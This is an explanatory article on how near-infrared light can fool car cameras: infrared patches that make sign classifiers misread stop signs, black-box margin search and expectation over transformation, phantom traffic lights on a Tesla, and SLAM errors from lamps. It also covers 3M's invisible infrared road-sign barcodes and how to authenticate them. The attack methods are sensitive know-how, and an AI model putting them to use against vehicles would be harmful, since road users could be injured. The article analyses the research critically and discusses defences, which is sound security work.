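# Infrared signs and signals that driving cameras see and human drivers do not

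## What can a car's camera see that its driver cannot?

Near-infrared light, with wavelengths of roughly 780 to 1,000 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), lies just beyond the red end of human vision, but the silicon image sensors in ordinary cameras can detect it. Most consumer cameras therefore have an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor, which blocks this light and keeps the picture close to what the eye sees. Some driving cameras lack this filter, so light that nobody in the car can see may change how a road sign appears in the images the car's software processes. Since 2021, several research groups have tested the extent of this effect.

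*Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) opens with a car approaching a stop sign. The driver sees a red octagon with white letters, but the car's camera also records a purplish patch on part of the sign, where the metal reflects infrared light from a roadside source. The patch changes the pixel values, and the car's traffic sign recognition (software that finds and classifies road signs in camera images) may then classify the stop sign as a speed limit sign. Cars generally do not show these images to the people inside, so the driver cannot spot the patch on a screen either. This matters most for driver assistance, where a human must watch the road and remains responsible. An alert driver can notice a sticker on a sign, or a visible projection, and take over, but cannot see an infrared patch.

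### The eye and the silicon sensor

The human eye responds to light from about 380 nm (violet) to about 700 nm (deep red). Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put the upper limit at about 760 nm in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, while Sato and colleagues count light as infrared from 780 nm. These figures differ partly by convention and partly because the eye's sensitivity fades gradually, so no single limit is exact.

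For *I Can See the Light*, a 2021 study of infrared attacks on automated vehicles, Wang, Yao and colleagues surveyed 100 men and 100 women, aged 18 to 50, on whether they could perceive infrared light. Three men and four women saw light at wavelengths beyond 780 nm, but nobody saw any beyond 900 nm. The researchers attribute the seven exceptions to a nonlinear optical process by which near-infrared light can still activate the eye's receptors.

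These counts are uncertain because visibility depends on how bright the source is and how dark the surroundings are, and the description of the survey states neither. Even if the volunteers resembled the wider population, zero out of 200 is compatible with a true share of up to about 1.5 per cent. The figure of 7 in 200 also seems to conflict with *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022), which notes that human eyes can still see a deep red glow from an 850 nm emitter in the dark. Designers of night-vision systems now prefer 940 nm, partly because the glow disappears at that wavelength. The survey may have used weaker lamps or a lit room, which would explain the difference, but that is a guess. It seems safest to treat "invisible" as a matter of degree between about 700 and 900 nm. A lamp that nobody notices at noon might look like a dull red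 point at night to someone looking straight at it, while its reflection off a sign would be fainter and harder to see.

A silicon sensor has a later limit, and a more definite one. Each pixel contains a photodiode, a piece of semiconductor in which an incoming photon can free an electron. The photon can do this only if its energy exceeds the band gap, the minimum energy an electron in that material needs before it can move and carry current. Photon energy falls as wavelength rises:

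E (in electronvolts) ≈ 1,240 / λ (in nanometres)

Silicon has a band gap of about 1.12 electronvolts, so the longest wavelength it can detect is about 1,240 / 1.12, or roughly 1,100 nm, which agrees with the limit Li and colleagues give. Silicon can detect light at 850 nm and 940 nm because photons at those wavelengths carry 1.46 and 1.32 electronvolts, well above the band gap.

A photon with enough energy to cross the band gap may still go undetected. The quantum efficiency, η, is the share of arriving photons that free an electron. Together with the wavelength, λ, in micrometres, it gives the current that a watt of light produces, R ≈ ηλ / 1.24 amperes per watt. Li and colleagues cite a sensor technology built for near-infrared use with an efficiency of 70 per cent at 850 nm and 50 per cent at 940 nm, or about 0.48 and 0.38 amperes per watt. Sensors not designed for infrared respond less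 strongly, but can still detect it. Wang and colleagues pointed infrared lamps of both wavelengths at two recent Sony sensors meant for ordinary photography, and each sensor detected both wavelengths.

A near-infrared camera needs something to light the scene, as an ordinary camera does. It differs from a thermal camera, which picks up the radiation that warm bodies themselves emit, at wavelengths about ten times longer (8,000 to 14,000 nm). By day the sun lights the scene. According to Li and colleagues, about 52 per cent of the solar energy that reaches the ground is infrared and 43 per cent is visible. Much of that infrared has wavelengths too long for silicon sensors to detect, but an unfiltered driving camera still takes in some of it all day, even when no one is attacking it.

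### Where false colour comes from

Cameras have no separate colour for infrared, so it appears in the picture as red, purple or magenta. The order in which light passes through the parts of a camera explains this false colour.

Light from the road passes through the lens and, if the camera has one, an infrared-cut filter. It then reaches the colour filter array, a mosaic of tiny filters with one over each pixel. The usual arrangement, the Bayer pattern, repeats a square of one red, two green and one blue filter. Each pixel measures only how much light reaches it during the exposure time, the period for which the sensor collects light for one image. Pixels do not measure wavelength, so a pixel counts as "red" only because a red filter covers it. An image processor then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels, corrects the colour balance and passes the result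 to the recognition software.

A camera's colour filters separate red, green and blue well enough but also let through near-infrared, which the sensor then records as colour. *Incorporating Near-Infrared Information into Semantic Image Segmentation* (2014) shows the leak with transmission curves for a Nikon D90 whose infrared-blocking filter had been removed. Red filters pass slightly more light between 700 and 800 nm than green and blue ones do, according to a tutorial on infrared filming by the cinema-camera maker RED. *WAHRSIS* (2016), a paper on a camera for photographing the whole sky, describes the same pattern. At 830 nm and beyond, all the filters are almost transparent and a colour sensor behaves much like a black-and-white one, according to the photography blog post *ir images without demosaicing revisted*.

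Infrared at 850 nm often comes out magenta instead of the expected grey, probably because of white balance, the step that multiplies the colour channels by different factors so that white paper looks white. Those factors are set for light that contains no infrared. To take invented but plausible numbers, a camera in daylight might multiply red by 2, green by 1 and blue by 1.5. An infrared patch that adds 60 units to every raw channel would then add 120 to red, 60 to green and 90 to blue, which is a purplish pink. Public Lab, a community science group, traced the magenta hue of photographs from home-modified cameras to the white balance. Wang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that infrared wavelengths lie close to red, but that would not account for the blue in magenta.

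The colour that infrared light produces in an image varies from one camera to the next. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, found that their infrared lamp changed the red channel most. Sato and colleagues shone a 780 nm laser at signs in front of an automotive camera and found that the blue channel changed most. At all but the lower laser settings, blue changed by at least 30 steps more than red or green on the usual scale of 256. An attacker therefore cannot predict the colour without testing a similar camera, and a defender who looks only for magenta may miss an attack.

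Zimmer and colleagues put the colour shift into a formula. For each colour channel c,

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c · VIS_r

where VIS_c is the pixel value in ordinary light, VIS_r is the value of the red channel, and ρ_c is a factor that they estimated from pairs of photographs, one with the infrared lamp and one without. The red channel presumably stands in for how strongly the surface reflects infrared. The factor shrinks as the surroundings get brighter, since a lamp of fixed strength then supplies a smaller part of the total light. Their measurements ran from 100 to 6,000 lux at the sign's surface. Direct sun can exceed that range more than tenfold, so the formula describes indoor light, dusk and dull days better than a bright noon.

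### Why a designer might leave the filter out

Cameras that make pictures for people need a filter because their sensors are inherently sensitive to near-infrared light, which would contaminate the image, as *Colouring the near infrared* explains. The Leica M8, a digital camera with inadequate infrared filtering, produced strong shifts towards magenta or purple under some lighting, according to the photography review site diglloyd. The site says Canon and Nikon cameras of the same period avoided the problem with far stronger filters, which reduced infrared light by about 17 stops. Each stop halves the light, so 17 stops cut it by a factor of about 130,000.

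Many machine-vision cameras, which feed images to a computer, come without an infrared-blocking filter, according to *Improving Visual Feature Extraction in Glacial Environments* (2019), a paper on computer vision over snow and ice. Researchers who study infrared attacks give three reasons for leaving the filter out of car cameras, some much better supported than others.

The best-supported advantage is sensitivity at night. Regulations limit dipped headlamps to a range of around 60 metres, and a sensor that also collects infrared has more light to work with. *Project AutoVision* (Heng, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes a research pickup truck with four colour cameras and twelve near-infrared ones. All the software that located the truck and perceived its surroundings ran on the near-infrared images, and the colour cameras were only for display. The team chose near-infrared cameras because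 they are more sensitive to light, and added infrared lamps that do not distract other drivers. The system that tracked the truck's own motion drifted by less than 1 per cent of the distance travelled, both by day and at night with the lamps on, and by less than 2 per cent at night with the lamps off. These results show that infrared lighting helps, but not how much a colour camera would gain from having its infrared-blocking filter removed, because the near-infrared cameras also lacked the colour mosaic that absorbs some of the light.

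The argument from lane markings is weaker. Zimmer and colleagues write that filters make lane markings harder to detect, and they cite Li and colleagues. But Li and colleagues compared near-infrared cameras with thermal ones, and found that the near-infrared cameras could detect lane markings and recognise traffic signs while the thermal cameras could not. Those tests don't show that an infrared-cut filter stops a colour camera from detecting lane markings, and drivers' experience with lane-keeping assistance suggests that such a camera can find a white line in daylight.

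On cost, Wang and colleagues point to more than 500,000 automated vehicles a year, each with several cameras, and Zimmer and colleagues make a similar calculation from Tesla's sales in the United States. Neither study gives a price per filter. Consumer cameras usually have one, which suggests that the part is cheap and that any real drawback is the expense of redesign or worse performance at night.

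Leaving out the infrared-blocking filter makes a camera's colours less accurate, but part of the loss is recoverable. The industrial-camera maker Adimec's *How does IR light influence camera color reproduction?* explains that engineers can recalculate the white balance and the colour-correction matrix for a camera without the filter, with trade-offs. Some sensors also reserve certain pixels for infrared, so that software can estimate how much of it has contaminated the colours. *Learning the image processing pipeline* (2016) simulated such a sensor and found a median colour error of 2.87, against 2.69 for an ordinary Bayer sensor, on a scale where a difference of 1 is about the smallest that a person can see. Sharpness also fell slightly. These losses are small, but the simulation covered natural indoor scenes and a sensor with its own infrared pixels, so it is weak evidence about an ordinary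 colour camera without the filter.

Other losses are harder to undo. *WAHRSIS* reports that extra infrared can push the red channel to its maximum value, after which no correction can recover the detail. RED's tutorial notes that red dyes in clothing often look brighter in infrared than white ones do in visible light. If the red of a road sign behaved the same way, infrared would wash out the contrast between the red background and the white lettering, and much of a stop sign's legibility depends on that contrast.

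Whether a particular production car has the filter is hard to establish from outside, since manufacturers seldom publish it.

### How software reads a sign

In the image processor's output, the infrared is part of the red, green and blue values, so the recognition software cannot distinguish it from visible light and treats it as paint.

That software comes in two main designs. In a single-stage system, one neural network scans the whole image once, draws a box around each sign and names its type. This is fast and takes little computation, but it works poorly with many types of sign. Sato and colleagues cite a finding that performance was not acceptable with 314 types, and they consider the design suited to driver assistance that needs only a few, such as stop signs and speed limits. In a two-stage system, one network finds anything that looks like a sign and cuts it out of the image, and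 a second network, the classifier, names its type. This handles hundreds of types but takes more computation.

The designs fail in different ways. A single-stage system may not draw a box around the sign at all, in which case the car does not detect it. A classifier spreads a total probability of 1 over the sign types it knows, so it always outputs one of them, and a disturbed image tends to produce a wrong name rather than no result.

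Experimenters usually build their own sign-recognition systems, and the quality varies even before anyone attacks them. The classifier that Zimmer and colleagues used for German signs identified 98.76 per cent of clean test images correctly. Their single-stage detector for stop signs and European speed limits scored 64.9 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed signs and false alarms. Sato and colleagues tested two-stage systems by cutting the signs out by hand, which tests only the classifier and assumes that the first stage has found the sign.

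### What counts as a successful attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. If x is the original image and δ the change, the model receives x′ = x + δ. In a purely digital attack, δ can be anything, but infrared light can only brighten pixels and tint them in the few false colours that the camera produces.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "speed limit 50" for a stop sign. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting the object, in practice by lowering the system's confidence below the threshold at which it draws a box.

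Suppose a classifier gives a clean stop sign scores of 0.90 for "stop", 0.06 for "yield" and 0.04 for "speed limit 50". With an infrared patch, the scores become 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. An untargeted attack, which only has to produce a wrong label, has succeeded because "yield" now has the highest score. An attack aimed at "speed limit 50" has failed. Zimmer and colleagues measure the distance to success as a margin, which is negative when the attack succeeds. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, here 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. For a targeted attack, it is the highest score among all the other labels minus the target's score, here 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. The attacker can use the margin to search for a pattern that works, by changing the pattern a little, keeping the change if the margin falls, and trying again.

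Such a search needs only black-box access, the ability to see a model's outputs for chosen inputs without seeing its internal parameters. All three traffic-sign studies, by Sato, Zimmer and Kühr and their respective colleagues, assume this kind of access, but a black-box attacker can still know something about the car. Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which recognition model the car uses and can query a similar one, and Kühr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the camera has no infrared-cut filter. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that someone might read the model's outputs through a debugging interface or watch how the dashboard displays a manipulated sign. A dashboard would show only the final label, though, and their search relies on the probabilities the model assigns to possible labels.

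The headline figure in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of trials or video frames in which the attack achieves its goal. Written out, it is

(number of inputs for which the goal is met) / (number of inputs tested)

and nearly everything depends on what the inputs are. Sato and colleagues count a sign as successfully attacked if the system either mislabels it or misses it. Zimmer and colleagues apply a separate criterion to each type of attack, and in their driving tests they count cropped video frames. Frames from one drive resemble each other closely. If a camera takes 150 frames while it passes one sign and the software misreads 135 of them, the rate is 90 per cent, but it comes from a single pass, and the next pass could go differently. Nor does a rate per frame settle what the car would do, since a vehicle might act on the first confident reading or wait for several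 that agree.

### Patterns that survive a change of view

A pattern that fools a model in one photograph often fails in the next. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the image, the angle changes, the light shifts and the camera shakes. Researchers deal with this through expectation over transformation, a technique that Zimmer and colleagues take from a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye and colleagues. The attacker optimises the pattern over many simulated views at once:

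minimise the average of L(ω(x′)) over many random ω

Here L is the margin from the example above, or a similar score, and each ω is a random change to the image, such as a tilt or a shift in brightness.

Suppose pattern A gives a margin of −0.60 in one view and +0.20 in four others, while pattern B gives −0.10 in all five. Someone with only the first photograph would choose A, which fails in the other four views. The average margin is +0.04 for A and −0.10 for B, so the technique selects B, which works in every view. A pattern with a good average can still fail from a particular angle.

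The studies simulate different conditions. Zimmer and colleagues vary the perspective by up to 35 degrees and the lightness by up to 20 per cent, shrink the sign to as little as 18 by 18 pixels, and add motion blur, slight misalignment of the pattern and changing backgrounds. Sato and colleagues use random noise, brightness, rotation and shear. Kühr and colleagues include glare from the light source. A search that has to satisfy too many conditions may find no pattern at all, so Zimmer and colleagues limited themselves to effects and ranges they could justify. The technique can also only prepare a pattern for conditions that are simulated, and none of the three lists includes rain on the windscreen or dirt on the sign.

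## Are there road signs meant for machines to read in infrared?

A few such signs exist, and all appear to be experimental. In 2017 the materials company 3M and the Michigan Department of Transportation (MDOT) put up signs near Detroit that carried an ordinary message for drivers and, on the same surface, a barcode that only an infrared camera could read. The barcode is a machine-only sign, meaning a marking that carries information for a sensor and is invisible to people. 3M wanted to help automated vehicles, but drivers can't see when one of its codes is wrong, just as they can't see a hostile infrared pattern on an ordinary sign.

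### How the code works

Snyder, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *"Invisible" 2D Bar Code to Enable Machine Readability of Road Signs*, explain why 3M thought ordinary sign recognition would fall short. Neural networks had reached 99.81 per cent accuracy on a German benchmark, but the benchmark contained only 43 types of sign. The United States has more than 500 federal signs, and many states add their own variants. Software that had to read the number on American speed limit signs got only 84.31 per cent right. A barcode avoids much of the guesswork because it encodes the message as digits, with extra digits for correcting errors.

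Road signs already have a surface that suits such a code. Tiny cube-shaped corners in their retroreflective sheeting send light back towards its source, so a sign looks bright to a driver sitting just behind the headlamps. 3M laminated a film over this sheeting to form the dark squares of the barcode. The film lets through about 92 per cent of visible light, half the light at 900 nm, and only about 1.5 per cent at somewhat longer wavelengths.

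The test car carried a 940 nm lamp next to a black-and-white camera fitted with a filter that admitted only light near that wavelength. The sign's sheeting reflected the lamp's light, so squares without film looked bright to the camera. In squares covered by film, the light had to cross the film twice, on the way in and on the way out. If 1.5 per cent gets through each time, only about 0.02 per cent (0.015 × 0.015) comes back, and the square looks black. Visible light also crosses twice, but about 85 per cent (0.92 × 0.92) gets through, so a driver sees at most a slight dimming.

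An ordinary driving camera would probably miss the code even without an infrared-cut filter. The film is nearly clear at 780 and 850 nm, and daylight at those wavelengths would drown out the pattern. A carmaker would have to add a lamp and a dedicated camera, or at least a dedicated filter.

Researchers at MIT have used the same principle on everyday objects. For *InfraredTags* (2022), they 3D-printed objects from a plastic that looks opaque but transmits infrared, and hid barcodes inside as air gaps or pieces of plastic that blocks infrared. Their later BrightMarkers, described in the thesis *Ubiquitous Metadata* (2024), contain a fluorescent plastic that absorbs infrared light and re-emits it at a different wavelength, so a filter on the camera can remove everything except the marker. The researchers could track markers one inch wide from more than two metres away. In proportion, that is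 like reading 3M's 56 cm wide road code from about 44 metres.

### How much fits on a sign

The code that 3M tested on the road was a grid of 11 by 11 squares. Some squares help the software find the grid, and the rest hold twelve blocks of eight bits. Six blocks carry the message and six carry error correction, enough to repair any three damaged blocks. The 48-bit message can have about 281 trillion values.

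Snyder and colleagues say the code could contain the sign's meaning, its precise GPS coordinates, its installation date and a unique identifier. These would not all fit in 48 bits, because coordinates to the nearest metre for any point on Earth take about 50 bits by themselves. A 48-bit code could hold coordinates within one region, or a serial number that the car looks up in a database. 3M also proposed a layout with squares of two sizes. From far away, a car could read one of 256 sign types from the large squares, then read 40 more bits of detail from the small ones as it came closer.

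### The trial on I-75

The trial took place in a construction zone on Interstate 75, where 3M also supplied short-range radio units and lane markings for wet weather (3M, 2017). The parts maker Magna provided cameras, according to AutoConnectedCar's *3M Connects Smart Signs with DSRC in MI Testing Connected Cars* (2017). An MDOT spokesman quoted in ForConstructionPros' *How Connected Vehicles Make Work Zones Safer* said ten of the orange barrels in the zone also had barcodes for infrared readers.

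Between May and September 2017, Snyder and colleagues drove past 15 coded signs along about 4 km of road at 35 to 90 km/h, and recorded how far away the system could read each code. The first version read codes from an average of 36 metres by day and 37 by night. After changes to the software and materials, the averages rose to 95 and 86 metres. At 90 km/h, a car reaches a sign 95 metres away in 3.8 seconds. The team considered 150 metres desirable for highway speeds.

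The team found no statistical difference between day and night, but that finding is doubtful. Their "night" began at 6 pm, and in Detroit the sun sets after 7 pm throughout those months, so some of the night readings were probably taken in daylight. The figures for the improved system also seem to contradict the finding. If the ranges of ±16 and ±17 metres given with the averages are standard deviations, a simple test on the 48 day and 46 night readings gives about a 1 in 100 chance of a gap this large if day and night did not differ. That test is weakened because repeated readings of the same few signs are not independent. More important for safety, the team published no rate of missed or false readings.

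3M's marketing figures were higher. Batchelor (2018), in *3M Connected Roads*, a set of slides by the company's business manager for the programme, claimed a read distance of 150 metres at 60 miles per hour (97 km/h). The equipment that Snyder and colleagues describe could hardly have achieved this. Software needs at least two pixels across each square of the code. Each square was about 5.1 cm wide, and the camera spread 2,448 pixels over 29.6 degrees, so at a distance of d metres one pixel covered about 0.00021 × d metres. The limit is therefore

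d ≈ 0.051 / (2 × 0.00021) ≈ 120 metres

Reaching 150 metres would take a larger code, a higher-resolution sensor or a narrower field of view. The slides may refer to different equipment, but the measured figures are safer to rely on.

In December 2018, MDOT (2018) announced nine permanent signs for year-round testing in Auburn Hills, a suburb with many car suppliers, and expected two more in 2019. It is unclear whether those signs are still in use or whether any carmaker has put a reader for them into a production car.

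The Texas A&M Transportation Institute tested 3M's codes in 2017 and was interested in other uses for them. The institute's *Testing of New Technology for Traffic Signs Shows Great Promise* reports that its engineer Paul Carlson suggested a code could record a sign's material and age, or let a car detect that it was travelling the wrong way. The car might then brake or call the emergency services by itself if the driver was incapacitated.

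### What the US rules require

The Federal Highway Administration writes the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the national standard for signs, signals and road markings in the United States. *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) uses the term "scanning graphics" for barcodes, QR codes and similar patterns. Road agencies generally may not display these graphics on signs as a way of obtaining information, except for small codes used for maintenance and inventory. However, agencies may use them on signs that drivers cannot readily see and that are meant only for pedestrians, people in parked vehicles or driving automation systems.

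The manual's new Part 5, on automated vehicles, adds a stricter condition. A code that supports driving automation "shall not be visible to the human eye", and the sign must look just as clear to road users. Wisconsin DOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* reproduces the text. FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023) explains that the agency added this condition to its original proposal after commenters warned that codes could make signs harder for people to recognise and read.

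The rule protects the driver's view of the printed sign, but it also means that if an agency adopts these codes, its own drivers, police officers and road crews cannot check them without equipment. Part 5 does not require anyone to use such codes or to prove that a code is genuine, and it leaves the standardisation of digital infrastructure outside the manual's scope.

These rules are still current. FHWA's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways* news page lists a March 2026 revision that made only technical corrections. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) includes the same requirement for invisible codes in California's state manual.

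### The traffic-light precedent

American roads had an infrared signal meant only for machines long before 3M's barcodes. In many cities, an approaching fire engine or ambulance flashes an infrared lamp in a set rhythm. A detector near the traffic lights picks up the rhythm, and the signal controller gives the vehicle a green light, which is called preemption. Early systems checked only the rhythm, so anyone with a suitable lamp could trigger them. In the early 2000s, sellers began to offer these lamps to private drivers.

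Legislators responded by punishing the sale and use of preemption transmitters. Maine's law dates from its 2003 public laws, according to the history in the Maine Legislature's *Preemptive Traffic Light Devices Prohibited*. Congress followed in August 2005 with section 39 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Knowingly selling a transmitter to an unauthorised user carries up to a year in prison, and unauthorised use carries up to six months. The offence covers "any mechanism" that can change a traffic signal's timing or sequence, so it also applies to radio devices.

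The law against misusing traffic signal preemption transmitters would not cover a forged barcode on a road sign, since the barcode changes no traffic signal, though other laws against tampering with signs might. When someone misuses a preemption transmitter, the lights visibly change, and the controller still gives conflicting traffic a red light that other drivers can see and obey. The misuse can still endanger pedestrians, because current US rules let preemption cut short the time they have to finish crossing. FHWA proposed to end this for emergency vehicles because of the danger, but dropped the change for lack of data. A false sign that only machines can read gives people no visible warning, and the first thing a driver notices may be that the car has braked.

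### How could a car know that a code is genuine?

3M recognised the problem early. Batchelor listed "encryptable" and "authenticatable" among the design goals, and showed an altered road sign that had fooled image-recognition software. But the paper by Snyder and colleagues doesn't describe how to achieve either goal. The error correction in their code repairs accidental damage but doesn't prevent forgery, because a forger can calculate the correct spare digits for any message.

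Encryption would not solve this either. It hides what a message contains, whereas a speed limit is public anyway. What a car needs is evidence of who issued the message, and a digital signature can provide that. The road agency creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to carmakers. For each sign, it uses the private key to compute a signature, s, from the message, m:

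s = Sign(private key, m)

The car reads both and runs a check with the public key:

Verify(public key, m, s) = true or false

If the result is true, someone with the private key approved exactly this message. Any change to the message, such as turning a 50 limit into an 80, makes the check fail. A forger without the private key has no practical way to compute a valid signature for the new message.

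Signing the code is difficult because signatures take up so much space. A common type takes 512 bits, more than ten times the whole message in 3M's trial. With the same proportion of error correction, a signed code would need a grid of roughly 35 by 35 squares. On a sign of the same size, the squares would be less than a third as wide, and the read distance would fall from 95 metres to about 30, which a car covers in 1.2 seconds at 90 km/h. A more practical design might keep the 48-bit code as a serial number and store the signed details in a map that the car downloads in advance.

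Neither design stops copying. Suppose an agency signs a code for a 100 km/h limit on a motorway, and someone reproduces it beside a school three kilometres away. The copy contains the same bits, so its signature and serial number would still be valid. A signature proves where a message came from, but not that the sign is standing where the agency put it.

The signed message therefore has to include the intended location, which the car compares with its own estimate of where the sign is. It should accept the code only if the signature is valid and

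distance(observed position, signed position) ≤ r

where r is the largest error the designer will tolerate. In the school example, any reasonable r would expose the copy. Closer cases are harder. If r is 30 metres, a copied motorway sign could pass on a service road 20 metres away, unless the message also specifies the road and the direction of travel. If r is only 5 metres, the car may reject genuine signs when tall buildings disturb its satellite reception.

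The location check also conflicts with one of 3M's proposed uses. Snyder and colleagues suggested that signs could help a car work out its position where GPS performs badly. A car that gets its position from a sign cannot use that position to check the sign. It needs independent evidence, such as the distance it has travelled since its last good satellite fix or surroundings it recognises from a map.

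A sign left outdated by mistake can pass both checks, because its signature and location are still correct. A road crew might finish its work and leave up a coded sign for a reduced speed limit, or cover the printed message but forget the barcode beneath. An expiry date in the signed message would help with temporary works, but the agency would need to send out cancellations when plans changed, and inspectors would need infrared readers to find leftover codes.

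A car could also compare the code with the printed sign. If the code gives 100 and the ordinary camera reads 50, there is reason to distrust both readings and use the lower limit. This restores some of people's ability to check the code, since anyone can see the printed number. The comparison doesn't work for information that isn't printed on the sign, such as its coordinates.

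## Can infrared light make a car see a traffic light or object that is not there?

At night and at close range, infrared light can make a car's software report a traffic light or object that is not there. In 2021, Wang and colleagues got a Tesla Model 3 to show a red traffic light on its screen when the signal in front of it contained only infrared lamps. They also caused large errors in an automated Lincoln's estimate of its position in a parking garage. These tests used cameras meant for ordinary driving, not the special reader a car needs to detect an infrared barcode on a road sign.

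The lamps pointed directly at the cameras, which is a suitable way to fake things that emit light, such as a traffic signal or a car's tail lamps. At night, both appear in camera images as small bright spots on a dark background. Infrared light adds a spot that appears magenta, which is close to red. It can hardly imitate a green light, so a car is more likely to stop unnecessarily than to drive through a red light.

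According to Wang and colleagues, the Model 3's forward and side cameras have clear filters where an ordinary colour camera has green ones. Clear filters let in more light, which helps at night, but they make the camera's colour measurements less accurate. The team suggests that an ordinary colour camera could tell the fake signal from a real red light, but does not report testing this.

Earlier evidence suggested that infrared light could not create such false detections. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a survey of attacks on car sensors, reported that light from infrared LEDs did not affect a camera, while a laser pointed straight at it blinded it for about three seconds. The camera in those tests may have had an infrared-cut filter. Blinding a camera, the aim of those tests, is also harder than faking a signal, because the light must flood much of the image rather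 than form one convincing spot.

### The red light on the Tesla's screen

The researchers could not tamper with a real traffic light, so they put infrared lamps inside a model about 31 cm tall. Despite the model's small size, the Tesla's screen showed a red signal, and with a stronger lamp it also showed a line where the car should stop. When the model hung too low, the software classified it as an obstacle instead.

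The car detected the fake signal from at most about 10 metres away, though Sato and colleagues later gave 12 metres for the same study. A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it would pass a signal it first detected at 10 metres. From 30 km/h it needs about 5 metres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. At this range the fake signal could stop a slow car, while a faster one might brake suddenly and surprise the driver behind. A full-sized signal might work from further away because it would fill more of the image.

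All of this assumes that the car acts on what it displays. An icon shows that the perception software has reported a red light. The car will brake for it only if a driver-assistance function that obeys traffic lights is switched on and determines that the light applies to the car's lane. The stop line is somewhat better evidence than the icon, because it suggests that the software had calculated where to stop. But Wang and colleagues recorded no braking or change of speed in the Tesla. They predict an unexpected stop before the driver can take over, which is plausible, but their only evidence for it is photographs of the screen.

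They also give no attack success rate or number of trials, so the results show that the software could make this mistake, but not how often it did.

### Phantom vehicles and camera warnings

The Tesla combines images from three forward cameras, and Wang and colleagues found that interfering with one did not change what the car reported. They therefore dazzled two with infrared light and used infrared lamps on a drone to fool the third. Only one vehicle was in front of the Tesla, but the screen showed a sedan, a truck and a pedestrian. The sedan may have been the real vehicle. They think the software mistook the drone's lamps for a vehicle's rear lights, which would explain the truck better than the pedestrian.

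The car gave no warning during this test, when only one of its three forward cameras still worked. When the researchers dazzled all three, it reported that the front camera was blocked or blinded, and dazzling a side camera also produced a warning. The study counts these warnings as a successful attack because they would confuse and annoy a driver who can see nothing wrong. They could equally count as a partial defence, since the car correctly reported that it could not see. The lack of a warning with one working camera is more worrying, because the software had nothing to check that camera against and kept drawing objects as normal.

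The drone makes this attack hard to keep secret. It was loud enough that the driver might hear it, and people in other vehicles might see it. The fake traffic light needs no drone, though somebody has to install it.

### How a camera tracks the car's own movement

The second half of the study concerns a different task, locating the car. Indoors, where satellite positioning is weak or absent, a car can work out its position by tracking how its surroundings shift in the camera image. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) means building a map of a place while estimating the car's position on it.

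Many SLAM programs save computing power by keeping only a small set of distinctive image points (*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, 2025). The Lincoln ran ORB-SLAM2, a widely used open-source program of this kind. It first looks for corners, which are pixels much brighter or darker than a run of the pixels around them. It then computes a short numerical description of each corner's neighbourhood and searches a later image for the same description. It uses the shift in the matched points to estimate how the camera has moved.

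The estimate is the camera position and direction, T, that best explains where the points now appear:

T* = the T that minimises Σ ‖q_i − π(T, P_i)‖²

P_i is the position of point i in space, q_i is where the point appears in the new image, and π gives where it would appear if the camera were at T. The points are fixed in this formula, so any shift in where they appear counts as camera movement.

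### A parked car that thinks it has moved

Suppose a parked car faces a wall 10 metres away. A point X metres to the right and Z metres ahead appears u pixels to the right of the image centre, where

u = f · X / Z

and f is the focal length in pixels, here 1,000. An infrared lamp straight ahead appears at u = 0. It goes out, and an identical lamp 1 metre to its right comes on, at u = 1,000 × 1 / 10 = 100. The two spots look alike, so the software matches them and concludes that a single fixed point has shifted 100 pixels to the right. If the car can only have moved sideways, it must have moved 1 metre to the left. (A left turn of about 6 degrees would shift the point by the same amount.)

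The software normally tracks many points. If nine real points on the wall stay still and the lamp shifts by 100 pixels, the sideways movement that minimises the squared errors corresponds to the average shift, 10 pixels. The software then places the parked car 10 cm to the left of its true position. Fifty such mistakes in the same direction would add up to 5 metres, but mistakes in alternating directions would largely cancel out.

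In practice, SLAM programs try to discard bad matches first. A common method tests many possible movements and keeps the one that fits the most points. In this example, nine points fit "no movement", so the program would discard the lamp and the error would vanish. But if six of the ten points were lamps with the same false shift, the program would keep the lamps, discard the four genuine points and report a movement of a full metre. A few infrared lamps in a detailed street should therefore do little harm. A garage with bare walls has fewer genuine corners, and identical lamps can outnumber them.

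### What happened in the parking garage

Wang and colleagues placed dozens of blinking infrared lamps around an indoor parking garage and drove the Lincoln through it at 6 to 8 km/h. Without the lamps, the SLAM trajectory was smooth and close to the real route. With the lamps on, it broke into disconnected pieces, and at one point it showed the car driving up into the sky. The team found that SLAM had matched lamps incorrectly between successive images, which fits the explanation above.

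They plot the trajectories but give no error in metres. Their only summary figure is six interventions in about 0.27 miles (430 metres), or one every 72 metres. The paper takes this figure from the plot of the failed trajectory, which has six numbered faults marked on it, so the "interventions" may be places where the position estimate failed rather than times when a driver took the wheel. A driver repeatedly taking the wheel would be much stronger evidence than an icon on a screen. The team also gives no matching count for the drive without lamps.

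Later experiments measured errors in similar software using visible patterns. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, showed a car's camera a pattern of identical dots. The program matched points outside the pattern correctly but confused those inside it, even though it had a filter for bad matches. Repetition caused the confusion without infrared light, which supports the 2021 explanation.

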